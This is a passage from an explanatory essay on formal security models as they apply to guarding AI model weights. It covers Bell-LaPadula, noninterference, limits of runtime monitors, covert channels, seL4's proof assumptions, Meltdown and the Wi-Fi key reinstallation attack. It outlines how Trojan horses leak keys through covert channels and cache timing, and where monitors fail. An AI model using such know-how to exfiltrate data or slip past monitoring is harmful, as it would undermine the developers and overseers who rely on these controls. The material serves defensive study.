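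McLean concluded that no definition based only on secure states can be adequate, because the fault in System Z is in how it moves from one state to the next. He proposed also defining a secure step, which, among other things, may not change any labels if it grants access. This rules out System Z. But his definition still let a system lower a file's label while nobody was using the file, and he admitted that this could obviously lead to breaches.

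He suggested that perhaps security has no single definition, and researchers should work out what the word means for each application. A weight store needs secrecy from outsiders, whereas a bank may care more about which transfers its officers make.

### Bell's reply

Some people responded to System Z with "Who cares?", since nobody would build such a computer. Bell gave a fuller answer in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security* in 1988. He distinguished "defined-security", which is what the model's definition covers, from "intuitive-security", which is what people mean by the word. He and LaPadula had deliberately included only three aspects of the intuitive idea in the definition. They wanted reviewers to ask separately whether the definition was appropriate and whether the reasoning based on it was correct. On this view, System Z has defined-security and exposes no error in the model,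 and anyone who objects to it can add another requirement.

Bell also argued that a rule like System Z's can be legitimate. He imagined a computer that soldiers carry close to the enemy. If they are about to be captured, it overwrites every file and then relabels everything as unclassified. The model represents who has access to a file but not what is in it, so it leaves out the overwriting. A modeller would see only a rule that relabels everything, and would have to ask the designer whether it was intended. The designer might say yes in the soldiers' case and "absolutely not" in another.

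This argument defends Bell and LaPadula well, but it is a weak defence of using their definition as a test of security. The soldiers' computer and the leaking weight store can go through the same change of labels. The difference is whether somebody destroyed the secrets first, and an evaluator can't learn that from the model. Bell's procedure works because the designer knows what the system is for.

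Bell was less convincing when he compared the dispute to one over the greatest common divisor. For 4 and 6, one mathematical definition of the term allows only 2, another also allows −2, and a third allows 0 as well. Bell said that these differences do not make any of the definitions inadequate. But someone simplifying the fraction 4/6 cannot divide by 0, so a definition can be inadequate for a particular purpose. System Z shows that defined-security is inadequate for keeping the weights from outsiders.

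Others had used the Bell-La Padula model for such purposes. McLean quoted the 1983 edition of the Orange Book, which described the \*-property as sufficient to stop Trojan horses from compromising information. Bell continued to think well of the model and, in *Looking Back at the Bell-La Padula Model* (2005), credited it with identifying principles "that endure today".

### When labels have to change

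The obvious fix is the principle of tranquility, whose strong form forbids changing an object's label after the system starts. Under this principle the weights in the example stay secret, and the system has to refuse the web program's first request. Bell pointed out that he and LaPadula had included the principle in a 1973 report. But McLean was examining their 1976 report, which did not mention it and contained a rule for changing an object's label. McLean found this understandable because a model that never allowed labels to change would be "too confining to be practical".

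An AI developer would soon run into this problem. It might decide to publish an old model's weights, which would then need a public label. Or it might discover that a model it had labelled public can help people carry out cyberattacks, and want to raise the label. If labels are fixed, the developer can publish the old model's weights only by having a trusted program copy them into a new public file. That program is exempt from the rule against writing to files with lower labels. The original file's label never changes, but the system's security now depends on what the trusted program copies.

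Bell's weaker form of tranquility lets labels change only when an authorised subject explicitly asks. This stops the web program as long as nobody has authorised it to change labels. The developer must then decide who may change labels and when, and the three rules don't help with that decision.

Bell's principle also applies only to objects. Subjects may still change their current level, and Rushby described a way to leak secrets through such changes. Suppose a Trojan horse working at the secret level reads a 256-bit encryption key that protects the weights. The system wipes the program's memory whenever its level drops, so the Trojan horse can't keep the key there. Instead, it assigns a public file to each bit and opens for reading the files whose bit is 1. It then closes the key file and drops to the public level. There it checks which public files are still open, reconstructs the key,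 and writes it to a public file. Reading public files is always allowed, so every state along the way is secure.

A similar trick uses the 1976 rule for changing an object's label. A Trojan horse raises the labels of some low files and leaves others alone, and an accomplice with a lower clearance reads the message by checking which labels have changed. Bell and LaPadula included a check in this rule that prevents untrusted subjects from lowering labels. Rushby considered the check "utterly essential" to any real security, but noticed that a system without it would still satisfy their definition.

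### Noninterference

A different approach defines security by what users can find out. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) did this several years before the dispute over System Z. Under its definition, one group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. A policy lists which groups must not interfere with which others. The usual military policy, for example, is that nobody interferes with users at lower levels.

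The definition compares what happened with what would have happened if some users had done nothing. Let *w* be the sequence of commands that users have given since the system started, and let out(*u*, *w*) be what user *u* sees after them. Let purge(*w*, *u*) be the same sequence after we delete every command from users who must not interfere with *u*. The system satisfies noninterference if, for every user *u* and every sequence *w*,

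out(*u*, *w*) = out(*u*, purge(*w*, *u*)).

System Z fails this test. Suppose the training program writes the weights to the file, and the web program then asks to read the file, reads it and sees the weights. If we delete the training program's command and run the rest again, the web program sees an empty file. The two outputs differ, so the training program has interfered with the web program. System Z has relabelled both programs, but this doesn't affect the result, because the developer's policy, which is outside the machine, specifies whose commands to delete. The definition also rules out the trick with raised labels, because the accomplice would see different labels if the Trojan horse had done nothing.

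Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, connected the two approaches. He proved that a system with fixed labels satisfies noninterference if it enforces the rules against reading up and writing down, and if "read" and "write" have their expected meanings. Under those meanings, a user's output may depend only on objects that user may read, and a command may change only objects its user may write to. The new contents may also depend only on objects that user may read. Bell and LaPadula had left the meanings of the two words to intuition, so somebody could satisfy their rules by calling reading "writing" and vice versa.

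Noninterference is harder to enforce than a ban on particular actions because it also depends on what would have happened with different inputs, and a monitor can observe only what actually happens. This is one reason why, according to *Mathematical Models of Computer Security*, security properties are more subtle than a list of forbidden behaviours.

Noninterference protects what secret users put into a system, but McLean pointed out in *Security Models and Information Flow* (1990) that some systems produce secrets from public input. For example, a machine could generate encryption keys from a public number and send every key to a public screen without violating noninterference. The definition tests whether deleting secret users' commands changes what public users see, and here there are no secret commands to delete.

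Model weights could leak in the same way. Suppose training is a built-in function of the machine, and a public user starts it on text from the internet. The weights are the developer's most valuable secret, but no secret user has contributed anything to them. McLean's remedy was to treat the program that does the calculation as a secret input. The developers of LOCK, a secure computer, added separate access rules. Both remedies require somebody to notice first that the result will be secret.

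Goguen and Meseguer also assumed that the same commands always produce the same output, so their definition does not directly fit AI models, which usually choose their words partly at random. Researchers extended the definition to systems whose output can vary by requiring, roughly, that whatever a public user sees could also have occurred with different secret inputs. McLean described a system that meets this requirement even though it has a public command that prints either a secret or a random string of characters. Any string could have come up by chance, so the user can never be certain that it is the secret. But a user who ran the command ten times and saw the same long string five times would have very good reason to think it was the secret.

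### Permitted release

For a deployed AI model, however, the main problem with noninterference is that it is too strict. Suppose the training program writes the weights and a customer then asks the model a question. If we delete the training program's command, there is no model and the customer gets no answer, so by the definition the training program has interfered with the customer. The developer could satisfy the definition by giving every customer answers that do not depend on the weights, but customers would not pay for them.

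Many ordinary systems have the same problem. McLean noted that a message about how much storage is free may depend on what secret users have stored, and that most owners tolerate this because preventing it would slow the system down too much. Encryption devices also have the problem, because the scrambled message they send over a public network depends on the secret text, even though it is useless to anyone without the key.

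A practical policy must therefore allow some influence, preferably by a route the owner has chosen. For the weight store, the developer might allow the store to influence the answering service and the service to influence customers, but forbid the store to influence customers directly. The original definition cannot express this policy, because it requires the developer either to forbid the store any influence on customers, even through the service, or to permit the store to send them anything.

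Goguen and Meseguer tried to handle such cases in their first paper but later recognised that their method was incorrect. Haigh and Young found a better definition. In the comparison, they delete a secret command only if no permitted intermediary acts after it. If the training program writes the weights and the answering service then uses them to reply to a customer, they keep the training program's command and the reply is allowed. They delete the command if the weights reach the customer without the service doing anything, and the comparison then reveals the leak. Rushby argued that one of Haigh and Young's theorems about verifying such systems was wrong, proved a replacement, and had a computer check his proof.

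This definition requires that information leave only through the answering service. It doesn't limit what the service may send, so a service that answers questions and one that prints the weights on request both satisfy it. Rushby's example was an encryption device that sends messages through an encryption unit and sends addresses, which the network has to read, around it through a bypass. One can prove that nothing leaves by any other path, but a bypass that also forwarded the unencrypted messages would pass the same test. Rushby wrote in a footnote that specifying what these components must do is "a separate problem".

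Somebody still has to decide how much the service may release. Goguen and Meseguer expected this kind of question and described four stages of work: finding out what security a community needs, stating those needs formally, modelling the system, and verifying that the model meets the statement. They said that only the last stage is purely mathematical.

The developer's limit on outbound data is an attempt at such a decision. If the service sends 500 million answers a day, averaging 2 kilobytes each, the limit has to be at least a terabyte a day. A compromised service could then send weights in place of answers and export all 2 terabytes in two days without exceeding the limit. The developer could also restrict the service to plain text, or limit the number of questions each customer may ask. Even then, genuine answers carry some information about the weights, and enough of them make distillation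 possible. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly left out what people can infer from information they are allowed to have, so a developer who wants to prevent distillation has to decide how many genuine answers to allow.

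## Which policies a mechanism can enforce

A developer that has decided what its model may reveal still needs a mechanism to enforce that decision, and for some policies none exists. The clearest results concern monitors, which observe a program while it runs and intervene when it is about to break a rule. Reference monitors, firewalls, and most protections in operating systems and processors work this way.

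### Safety properties

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what a monitor can enforce if it can only stop the program. He treated an execution as a finite or infinite sequence of steps, such as reading a file or sending a message. He defined a policy as a yes-or-no test on the set of all executions a program could produce. He made this definition broad so that it would cover noninterference as well as ordinary access rules.

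A monitor has much less to work with than the whole set. It observes a single execution, one step at a time. It has no information about later steps, or about what the program would have done with different inputs. These limits lead to three conditions on any policy that it can enforce:

- **The policy judges each execution separately.** There must be a test *p* on single executions, such that a program satisfies the policy exactly when each of its possible executions passes *p*. Schneider calls a policy of this kind a property.
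- **Later steps cannot repair a violation.** If a finite execution fails *p*, every continuation of it must fail too. A program may stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let a violation pass on the chance that the program will put it right.
- **Every violation shows after finitely many steps.** If an infinite execution fails *p*, some finite beginning of it must already fail. Otherwise there is never a moment at which the monitor should act.

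A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property, which roughly means that some specified bad event never happens. The weight store's three rules are all safety properties. Their bad events are, respectively, a read by an unapproved program, the admission of a program with fewer than two approvals, and a transfer that takes the day's traffic over the limit. The developer can give each rule its own monitor, because monitors working together allow only what every one of them allows.

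The policy "No customer waits forever for an answer" is not a safety property. However long a customer has waited, the answer could still come, so no finite execution proves a violation.

### Two policies for the weight store

A security policy might forbid sending data over the network after reading the weights. Schneider used a rule of this form, with files in place of weights, to show how a monitor can work as an automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states.

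This automaton has two states, "unread" and "read", and starts in "unread", where it accepts every step, including network sends. Only a step that reads the weights moves it to "read", where it accepts every step except a send. Because it has no move for a send in that state, the monitor stops the program just before the send happens. For example, if a program sends a greeting, reads the weights, does a calculation and tries to send the result, it completes the first three steps and the monitor stops it before the fourth.

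The developer has to decide whether this automaton monitors a single program or the whole machine. If each program has its own automaton, one program can read the weights and copy them to a temporary file, and another can send that file without having read the weights. A single automaton for the whole machine prevents this, but then the machine can never answer a customer after loading the model. Schneider added that the rule means what people expect only if the monitor recognises every way of sending, some of which may be "buried deep within the bowels" of the system.

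A policy might require that the outputs reveal nothing about the weights. In a small example, the weights are a single bit and each program prints a single bit. One program prints a random bit, and another prints a copy of the weights.

| Weights | Output | Program that prints at random | Program that copies the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Possible | Possible |
| 0 | 1 | Possible | Impossible |
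| 1 | 0 | Possible | Impossible |
| 1 | 1 | Possible | Possible |

The random program reveals nothing, so a monitor that enforced exactly this policy would have to allow all four executions. Both executions of the copying program are among those four, so the monitor would also have to allow that program, which reveals everything. The copying program leaks because the executions in the two middle rows are impossible for it, and a monitor that observes one execution cannot detect that another is impossible.

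By Schneider's argument, the secrecy policy fails the first condition, so no monitor of the kind he studied can enforce exactly that policy. He noted that monitors described as preventing information flow enforce some stricter policy. The ban on sending after reading is one such policy, at least for information that travels in messages, and it also blocks harmless messages such as "job finished".

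### Monitors with more power

Schneider's monitor can only prevent wrong actions, so it can't ensure that the right one happens. In his example from electronic commerce, once a seller has taken a customer's money, a monitor can block every action except delivery, but the seller may still do nothing.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied a stronger kind of monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress a program's actions and insert its own. They required it to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it does not change the effect of executions that already obey the policy.

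Suppose the developer requires a log entry after every batch of changes to the weights. A batch without its entry breaks the rule, but the program can repair the violation by writing the entry, so the rule is not a safety property. A monitor that can only stop the program must either stop it at the first change, which also stops programs that would have written the entry, or let the change through and risk that the entry is never written. An edit automaton can hold the changes back while telling the program that they have taken effect. When the program writes the log entry, the automaton releases the changes and the entry together. If the program never writes the entry, the weights stay as they were. Databases use the same method to make sure that a transaction takes effect completely or not at all.

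Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce every reasonable renewal property. A policy is reasonable if a program that does nothing obeys it and a computer can check whether any given finite execution does. It is a renewal property if an execution that never ends obeys it exactly when that execution keeps reaching points at which the execution so far obeys it. All reasonable safety properties are renewal properties, and so is the log rule.

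The method works only for actions that the monitor can postpone. It can't hold back an email until the program has seen the reply, because the recipient can't reply before getting the email. The answering service has the same problem, because a customer's next question depends on the last answer. Edit automata still observe only one execution at a time, so they can't enforce the secrecy policy.

A real monitor also has less control than Schneider's basic model assumes. He noted this for a rule that nobody may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource. The rule is a safety property, because a violation can be detected as soon as the time is up. But stopping the program doesn't stop the clock, so no monitor can enforce the rule. A monitor can enforce a limit counted in program steps, because halting the program prevents any further steps.

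*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes controllable actions, which a monitor can block, from actions it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. One example policy forbids logins for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce this by counting the ticks and blocking any login that comes too early. Another policy requires the system to deliver within three time units of a request. A monitor can't enforce this one, because if the delivery hasn't come in time, the next tick breaks the rule and the monitor can't block the tick.

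"Enforceable Security Policies Revisited" gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a policy to be enforceable, whereas Schneider had given only a necessary one. The action that first violates the policy must always be one that the monitor can block. A computer must be able to decide whether an execution is permitted so far, and the policy must allow a system that has not yet done anything.

Basin and colleagues also mention administrative decisions, which most monitors can observe but not block. A natural rule for the weight store is that no program may have the weights open without a valid approval. If a manager withdraws an approval while the program is reading, the withdrawal immediately breaks the rule, and the monitor can't prevent it. The monitor can instead enforce a rule that no program may read any more of the weights after a withdrawal, but the program keeps what it has already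 read. The monitor has even less control over a courier who carries disks out of the building, because it doesn't observe him at all.

Basin and colleagues showed that a designer can use an algorithm to check in advance whether a monitor can enforce a policy, provided the policy is written as a finite automaton, like the two-state example. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so as far as anyone knows, the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the policy. No algorithm can decide every case for policies written as pushdown automata, which also have an unlimited stack of memory.

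### Checking a program before it runs

Static analysis examines a program's text instead of its behaviour, so it can draw conclusions about all the program's possible executions. It can distinguish the program that prints at random from the one that copies the weights, because only the second contains an instruction to print them. One form is proof-carrying code, which Schneider describes as an alternative to monitoring. The supplier delivers a program with a proof that it obeys the policy, and the customer's computer checks the proof before running the program.

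However, no analysis can give the right answer for every program. A program might run a calculation and print the weights only if the calculation finishes. To decide whether this program leaks the weights, the analysis has to decide whether the calculation finishes, and computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for all calculations. An analysis that never approves a leaking program must therefore reject some harmless ones.

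Early tools for tracing information through a system had this problem. Millen recalls in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that some of the methods found leaks that didn't exist, which people called "formal flows". People also used the tools only a few times, because the tools analysed formal specifications, which programmers disliked writing.

Static analysis and monitoring can be combined. Ligatti and colleagues cite a result by Hamlen, Schneider and Morrisett that a monitor with access to the program's text can enforce more properties than static analysis can. But neither method helps with the answering service if the policy is that outputs reveal nothing about the weights, because a correct analysis would reject any service whose answers depend on them.

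### Whether a right can reach the wrong person

Access rules are safety properties, so a monitor can enforce them without exception. But the rules usually let people pass rights on to others, and a chain of permitted steps may give the right to read the weights to someone who should never have it. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked in *Protection in Operating Systems* whether a computer could check for such chains in advance.

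They modeled a system as a table of rights, like the one James Anderson's reference monitor checks, and a fixed list of commands that change the table. Each command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, performs basic operations such as entering a right, deleting one, or creating a user or file. For example, a command might let the owner of a file give a colleague the right to read it. A right leaks if some sequence of commands can enter it in a cell of the table that did not contain it. Since a legitimate owner can usually leak a right on purpose, anyone checking whether a right can leak first removes from the table the users they trust not to leak it.

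Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide for every such system whether a right can leak. They used the table to simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it will ever reach its final state.

Each user in the simulation represents one cell of the tape and owns the user who represents the next cell, which keeps the cells in order. The symbol in a cell is a right that the user has over itself. The machine's current state is another right of this kind, and only the user at the machine's current position has it. For each possible move, a command deletes the old symbol and state and enters the new ones. If the machine moves past the last cell used so far, the command also creates a new user. The right that represents the final state can enter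 the table only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always detect leaks could therefore always determine whether a Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

Some restricted systems escape this result:

- Harrison and colleagues found an algorithm for systems in which each command performs only one basic operation. They admitted that such systems are "not terribly realistic". A single command can't create a file and make its creator the owner, for example.
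- An algorithm also exists if no command creates users or objects, because the number of possible tables is then finite. But this problem is PSPACE-complete too. With 20 users, 50 files and 3 rights there are 3,000 entries that can be present or absent, and so 2³⁰⁰⁰ possible tables.
- Designers can choose rules that make the question easy. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of Bishop's textbook, mentions a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in the same year, in which the time needed to decide it grows only in proportion to the size of the system.

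Tripunitara and Li later found a mistake in the proof for one-operation commands, a mistake that several textbooks had copied (*The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*). The proof ignored deletions, but under the 1976 definition a right also leaks if the system takes it from a user and then gives it back. They repaired the proof, and the result stands. They also examined definitions of a leak that are closer to what an owner would ask, such as whether a particular program can ever obtain the right to read a particular file. No algorithm can decide that for every system either.

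Despite the theorem, it is still possible to prove that a particular system is safe, as Harrison and colleagues stressed. They compared this to designing a programming language. No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but designers can still write an unambiguous one and prove that it is. An AI developer could similarly choose simple rules for its weight store, under which only two named administrators can grant the right to read. The developer could then easily list who might obtain that right, but the list would be correct only if the administrators granted it to the people who should have it.

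### The confinement problem

A program with only the rights it needs can still pass on what it reads. Suppose the developer buys a program from another firm to compress the weights. The program has to read the weights, but the developer doesn't want the other firm to learn anything about them. Lampson (1973) named this the confinement problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, and observed that a customer whose data leaks this way usually gets no sign of it.

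Lampson listed ways the program could get data to its maker. Some are obvious, such as leaving a file in the maker's directory or sending a message. Others use things that nobody regards as messages. The maker receives a copy of the bill for the service, so the program could encode a few bits in the amount. It could also vary how heavily it uses the machine, and another program could measure the resulting changes in speed. Lampson called this last kind a covert channel. People now also use the term for leaks through shared storage, where a program can signal by locking a file or filling a disk.

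Total isolation would solve the problem, but Lampson thought it impractical, because a program that may not call on any other program can't ask the operating system for disk space. He proposed an operating system that the customer trusts to block every channel. The customer would decide in advance what goes into each one, such as the amount of the bill, and the operating system would make the program conform, if necessary by slowing it down or adding pointless disk activity. This requires finding all the channels first, and Lampson doubted that there would ever be a rigorous way to do so in even a moderately complex system.

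Early in his career at MITRE, Millen proved that the kernel of an experimental secure operating system satisfied the Bell–LaPadula model. In a meeting soon afterward, the kernel's designer explained how a program with a high clearance could signal to one with a lower clearance by using up the disk quota. The lower program could detect the signal by checking whether any space was left, without reading a secret file. Millen's proof did not rule this out because it was about reading and writing files, and the model did not count the quota as a file.

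Because blocking a channel can take substantial resources, Lampson suggested limiting its capacity instead if the customer could accept some leakage. The Orange Book gave guidelines for capacity in a section called *A Guideline on Covert Channels*. It classed capacities above 100 bits per second as high, since many computer terminals of the time ran at about that rate, and considered those below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. It also recommended that, where possible, a system should be able to record the use of any channel that could exceed 1 bit in ten seconds.

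Such a limit protects a secret only if the secret is large enough. Two terabytes of weights are 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, which would take about 500,000 years to leak at 1 bit per second. Millen reports that hardware channels can carry thousands of bits per second and are almost unavoidable, but even at 5,000 bits per second the leak would take a century. He also points out, however, that the most valuable secret may be a 512-bit encryption key, which would leak in less than nine minutes at 1 bit per second. If the courier's disks had been encrypted, the thief at the storage firm would have needed only the key.

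Engineers can slow the channels further. Some systems add random errors to the clock that programs read, or random delays to the messages programs send each other. Millen describes a system that adds an adjustable delay to every request to the operating system. The administrator can slow the leak as much as he likes, but this slows legitimate programs too.

Covert channels are also difficult for an attacker to use. According to Millen, the attacker must get a Trojan horse into the system, have it find the right data, and run a second program to receive the signal, all without setting off alarms. For years nobody would say publicly whether anyone had used a covert channel maliciously. Millen reports that Bob Morris finally answered with the single word "Yes" at a workshop.

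### Substitute policies

Designers often can't enforce the policy they want, so they enforce a similar one. Schneider showed that this can be safe if the substitute is stricter, because a monitor that enforces the stricter policy also enforces the original. But the stricter policy also stops some harmless executions, and the strictest policy permits no executions. A developer with paying customers can't block many harmless executions, so its substitutes are usually too loose in some respects even where they are too strict in others.

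| Policy the developer wants | Substitute that a mechanism can enforce | What remains unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs reveal nothing about the weights | Only the answering service may send data out, and only as plain text | Whatever the answers reveal, including enough for distillation |
| A guard responds to every alarm within three minutes | The store refuses all reads once an alarm has gone unanswered for three minutes | Anything a thief copies in those three minutes |
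| The right to read the weights never reaches an untrustworthy person | Only two named administrators can grant the right | Weights that someone obtains by deceiving or bribing an administrator |
| The compression program gives its maker no information | No known covert channel carries more than 1 bit per second | Encryption keys, and anything sent through channels that nobody has found |

The enforced rules don't forbid most of what the right-hand column lists, so it lies in a requirement gap. The developer in the earlier example hadn't thought of backup disks, but designers who choose a substitute policy can see at least part of what it leaves out. They can record that part and protect it by other means, such as keeping encryption keys in separate hardware that the compression program can't read. If they record only the substitute, an engineer who later tests the system against its written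 policy will find no violation and have no reason to check whether the keys are protected.

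## What a proof about a system leaves out

Testers can try only some of the ways a program might run. Formal verification replaces tests with a mathematical proof, usually one that a computer checks step by step. The proof shows that the program meets its specification, a description of what it should do, in every run allowed by a set of assumptions about everything around the program, such as the processor and the other software. An attacker can still succeed in a run that the assumptions exclude, or by doing something that the specification permits.

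Suppose a machine next to the weight store may send out at most 4 billion bytes a day. Before each transfer, a program adds the size of the transfer to the day's total and sends the data only if the sum is within the limit. A short induction proves that the total never exceeds the limit, since it starts at zero and every permitted transfer leaves it at or below 4 billion. But if the computer keeps the total in 32 bits, it starts again from zero after 4,294,967,295. If the total is 3.9 billion and somebody asks to send another 500 million bytes, the computer gets a sum of about 105 million and sends the data. The proof was about whole numbers of any size, but the program uses 32-bit numbers. A proof about the machine's arithmetic would have exposed the error, though it would still assume that the data has no other way out.

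### What the seL4 proofs cover

The strongest example of such a proof is for seL4, a microkernel, which is a small operating system core with full control of the machine. It divides memory among programs, passes messages between them, and leaves most other work to ordinary programs. If it works correctly, an attacker who takes over one program can't reach the memory of the others. seL4's maintainers claim that no other operating system kernel has evidence this strong for its security and correctness.

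Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, summarises the result in *The Proof*. The kernel's binary code (the instructions that the processor executes) does what an abstract specification describes "and nothing more". Other proofs show that programs can't change data without permission (integrity) or learn it without permission (confidentiality). The group warns that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean or what you want".

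On some types of processor, the proof extends to the binary code. An automatic tool verifies the compiler's output, so owners of those machines don't have to trust the compiler. This deals with the worry James Anderson raised in 1972 about a backdoor planted in the compiler, at least for the kernel itself.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions that remain. The main ones are below, with examples of how each could fail in a machine that holds model weights.

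| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The assembly code is correct (about 340 lines on ARM processors) | A programmer made a mistake in the code that switches into or out of the kernel |
| The start-up code, about 1,200 lines, leaves the kernel in a correct initial state | An error there gives a program access to the kernel's memory from the beginning |
| The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it | A supplier delivers an altered chip |
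| Devices that access memory directly are absent or behave properly | A faulty driver lets a network card overwrite the kernel |
| For confidentiality only, the model of the hardware includes every relevant channel for information | A program learns a secret by measuring how long something takes |

An AI developer would have trouble with the fourth assumption. Machines that run large models rely on specialised chips and fast network cards that read and write memory directly. seL4's maintainers say the proof carries over only if someone formally verifies the drivers for such devices. The developer would have to verify the drivers for its AI chips or use seL4 only on simpler machines, such as one that checks approvals for the store. Even there, the proof covers the kernel but not the program that checks approvals.

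The maintainers see an exhaustive list of assumptions as an advantage rather than a limitation, because a reviewer can concentrate on a few small, specific pieces instead of many thousands of lines of code. That is right about the assembly code, which a careful person can read in a few days, but less convincing about the hardware, since no reviewer can inspect everything a modern processor does.

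### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks on widely used processors. To save time, a processor starts running instructions before it has determined whether they should run, and discards the results if they shouldn't. In Meltdown, the attacker's program tries to read a byte of memory it isn't allowed to read. By the time the processor cancels the read, it has already used the byte to choose which of 256 other memory locations to load into its cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. Cancelling the read doesn't undo the change to the cache. The program then times how long each of the 256 locations takes to read, and the fastest one reveals the byte. Spectre uses similar effects to make another program leak data from its own memory.

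Meltdown is easier for an attacker to use than the covert channels of the previous section because it doesn't require a Trojan horse that has access to the secret and sends it. The processor enforces its access rule throughout, so a read never returns the forbidden byte to the program.

A mathematical model in which a refused read has no effect can't represent this attack. However, Spectre and Meltdown did not refute a theorem about seL4. The confidentiality proof assumes that the model captures all relevant channels, but seL4's maintainers write that "we know this not to be the case". They say the proof covers channels through the kernel's storage but not timing. They still consider the proof valid, because its conclusion applies only to channels in the model and no proof about information flow can be absolute. The assumption doesn't affect the proofs of integrity and functional correctness.

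This is a good defence of the mathematics. But an owner who hears that somebody has proved the kernel keeps data secret will probably not realise that the proof excludes the cache, and the attacks showed that stealing data through the cache is practical.

Researchers working on seL4 have since developed time protection, which extends the separation between programs from memory to timing. The kernel gives each program its own part of a shared cache. When switching programs, it clears whatever it can't divide and makes the switch take a fixed amount of time. The method still assumes that the processor lets the kernel divide or clear everything that affects timing, but this is a narrower and more explicit assumption than that the hardware leaks nothing.

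### The Wi-Fi handshake

Verification can also miss flaws in how two components work together, even when each is secure on its own. WPA2, a protocol that encrypts Wi-Fi traffic, has two main parts. The first is the four-way handshake, in which a laptop joining a network exchanges four messages with the access point, usually a router, to agree on a new key. The second is an encryption protocol that uses the key to scramble each packet of data.

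Both the handshake and the encryption had security proofs. In 2005, He, Sundararajan, Datta, Derek and Mitchell analysed the handshake and concluded that it produces a strong, secret key even if an attacker alters and replays messages. Other researchers had proved that the encryption is secure as long as a device never uses the same packet number twice with the same key. The device sets this number to zero when it installs a key and increases the number with every packet.

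The condition matters because the key and the packet number together determine the keystream, a string of bits that the device combines with the message. Each 1 in the keystream flips the corresponding bit of the message, and each 0 leaves it unchanged. If the keystream is 0110, the message 1010 becomes 1100. If the device uses the same keystream for the message 0011, it sends 0101. An attacker who knows or guesses the first message can recover the keystream by seeing which bits changed between 1010 and 1100, then use it to decrypt 0101 without the key.

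In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens showed in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* how to force such a repetition. The attacker gets between the laptop and the access point and relays their messages.

1. The access point sends the third message of the handshake. The laptop installs the key, sets the packet number to zero and sends the fourth message as confirmation.
2. The attacker holds the confirmation back. Meanwhile the laptop begins to send encrypted packets.
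3. The access point has received no confirmation, so it sends the third message again, as the standard tells it to.
4. The laptop installs the same key a second time and resets the packet number to zero. Its next packets reuse the earlier keystreams.

The attacker learns nothing about the key, so the 2005 result about its secrecy remains true. The handshake proof guaranteed a secret key, but the encryption proof also needed packet numbers that never repeat, and nobody had proved that the handshake prevents them from repeating. A proof that relies on an assumption about another component is useful only if somebody establishes that assumption, and a security proof for that component may establish something else. This was a model gap for the encryption, because its proof assumed that packet numbers would not repeat, and a requirement gap for the handshake, because its designers had not required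 a device to install each key only once.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), wrote that apparently nobody had looked closely at how the two parts worked together. He thought this was mainly because the analysis is hard, since the number of cases grows exponentially as a protocol gains pieces. He also blamed the IEEE, the engineering association that publishes the standard, for making its documents hard to obtain and for not describing precisely how a device should move through the handshake. A commenter objected that combining the proofs would have been easy, and that the flaw would have been found if the IEEE had required a proof before approving the protocol.

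Later work gives each of them some support. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, built the first formal model detailed enough to detect the attack, three years after the attack was published. The analysis was difficult because the standard is more than 3,000 pages long and its mechanisms share numbers and counters in ways that are hard to predict. Even a power-saving sleep mode turned out to matter for security. But when Cremers and colleagues left the countermeasures out of the model, it exhibited the attack, as the reader had said a proof attempt would.

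Models of this kind usually treat encryption as perfect, meaning that an attacker without the key learns nothing. To get this result, Cremers and colleagues had to drop that assumption and let their attacker exploit repeated packet numbers.

The repairs show why a proof was useful. Vanhoef and Piessens first suggested countermeasures and defended them with informal arguments. The IEEE adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens published new variants of the attack that bypassed both. They then proposed further countermeasures, and Cremers and colleagues proved that some of these stop every such attack in the model.

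The proof covers the design, but manufacturers can still implement that design incorrectly. On Android 6 phones, the software erased the key from memory after installing it, so the repeated message made the phone install a key of all zeros. An attacker already knew this key and didn't need to work out any keystreams.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

WPA2 is one case, and people remember it because it failed. To see how verified software fares more generally, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. Each lets several computers hold copies of the same data and answer requests as if they were one computer. Keeping the copies consistent when machines crash or messages go missing requires a complicated protocol, which programmers often get wrong.

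Fonseca and colleagues read the source code and documentation to find assumptions that might be false, and wrote tests for them. They also built a tool that caused faults an operating system permits, such as duplicated network packets or interrupted disk writes. When they found a bug in one system, they checked the others for it. They spent more than eight months searching for mistakes in the protocols.

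They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols. Eleven were in or around the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. One let a user hide a second command inside a request, because Verdi separated commands with spaces and line breaks and didn't check whether the user's text contained any. If an AI developer kept its list of approved programs in such a database, somebody allowed only to look up approvals might have been able to add one. Another bug made Verdi delete its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data.

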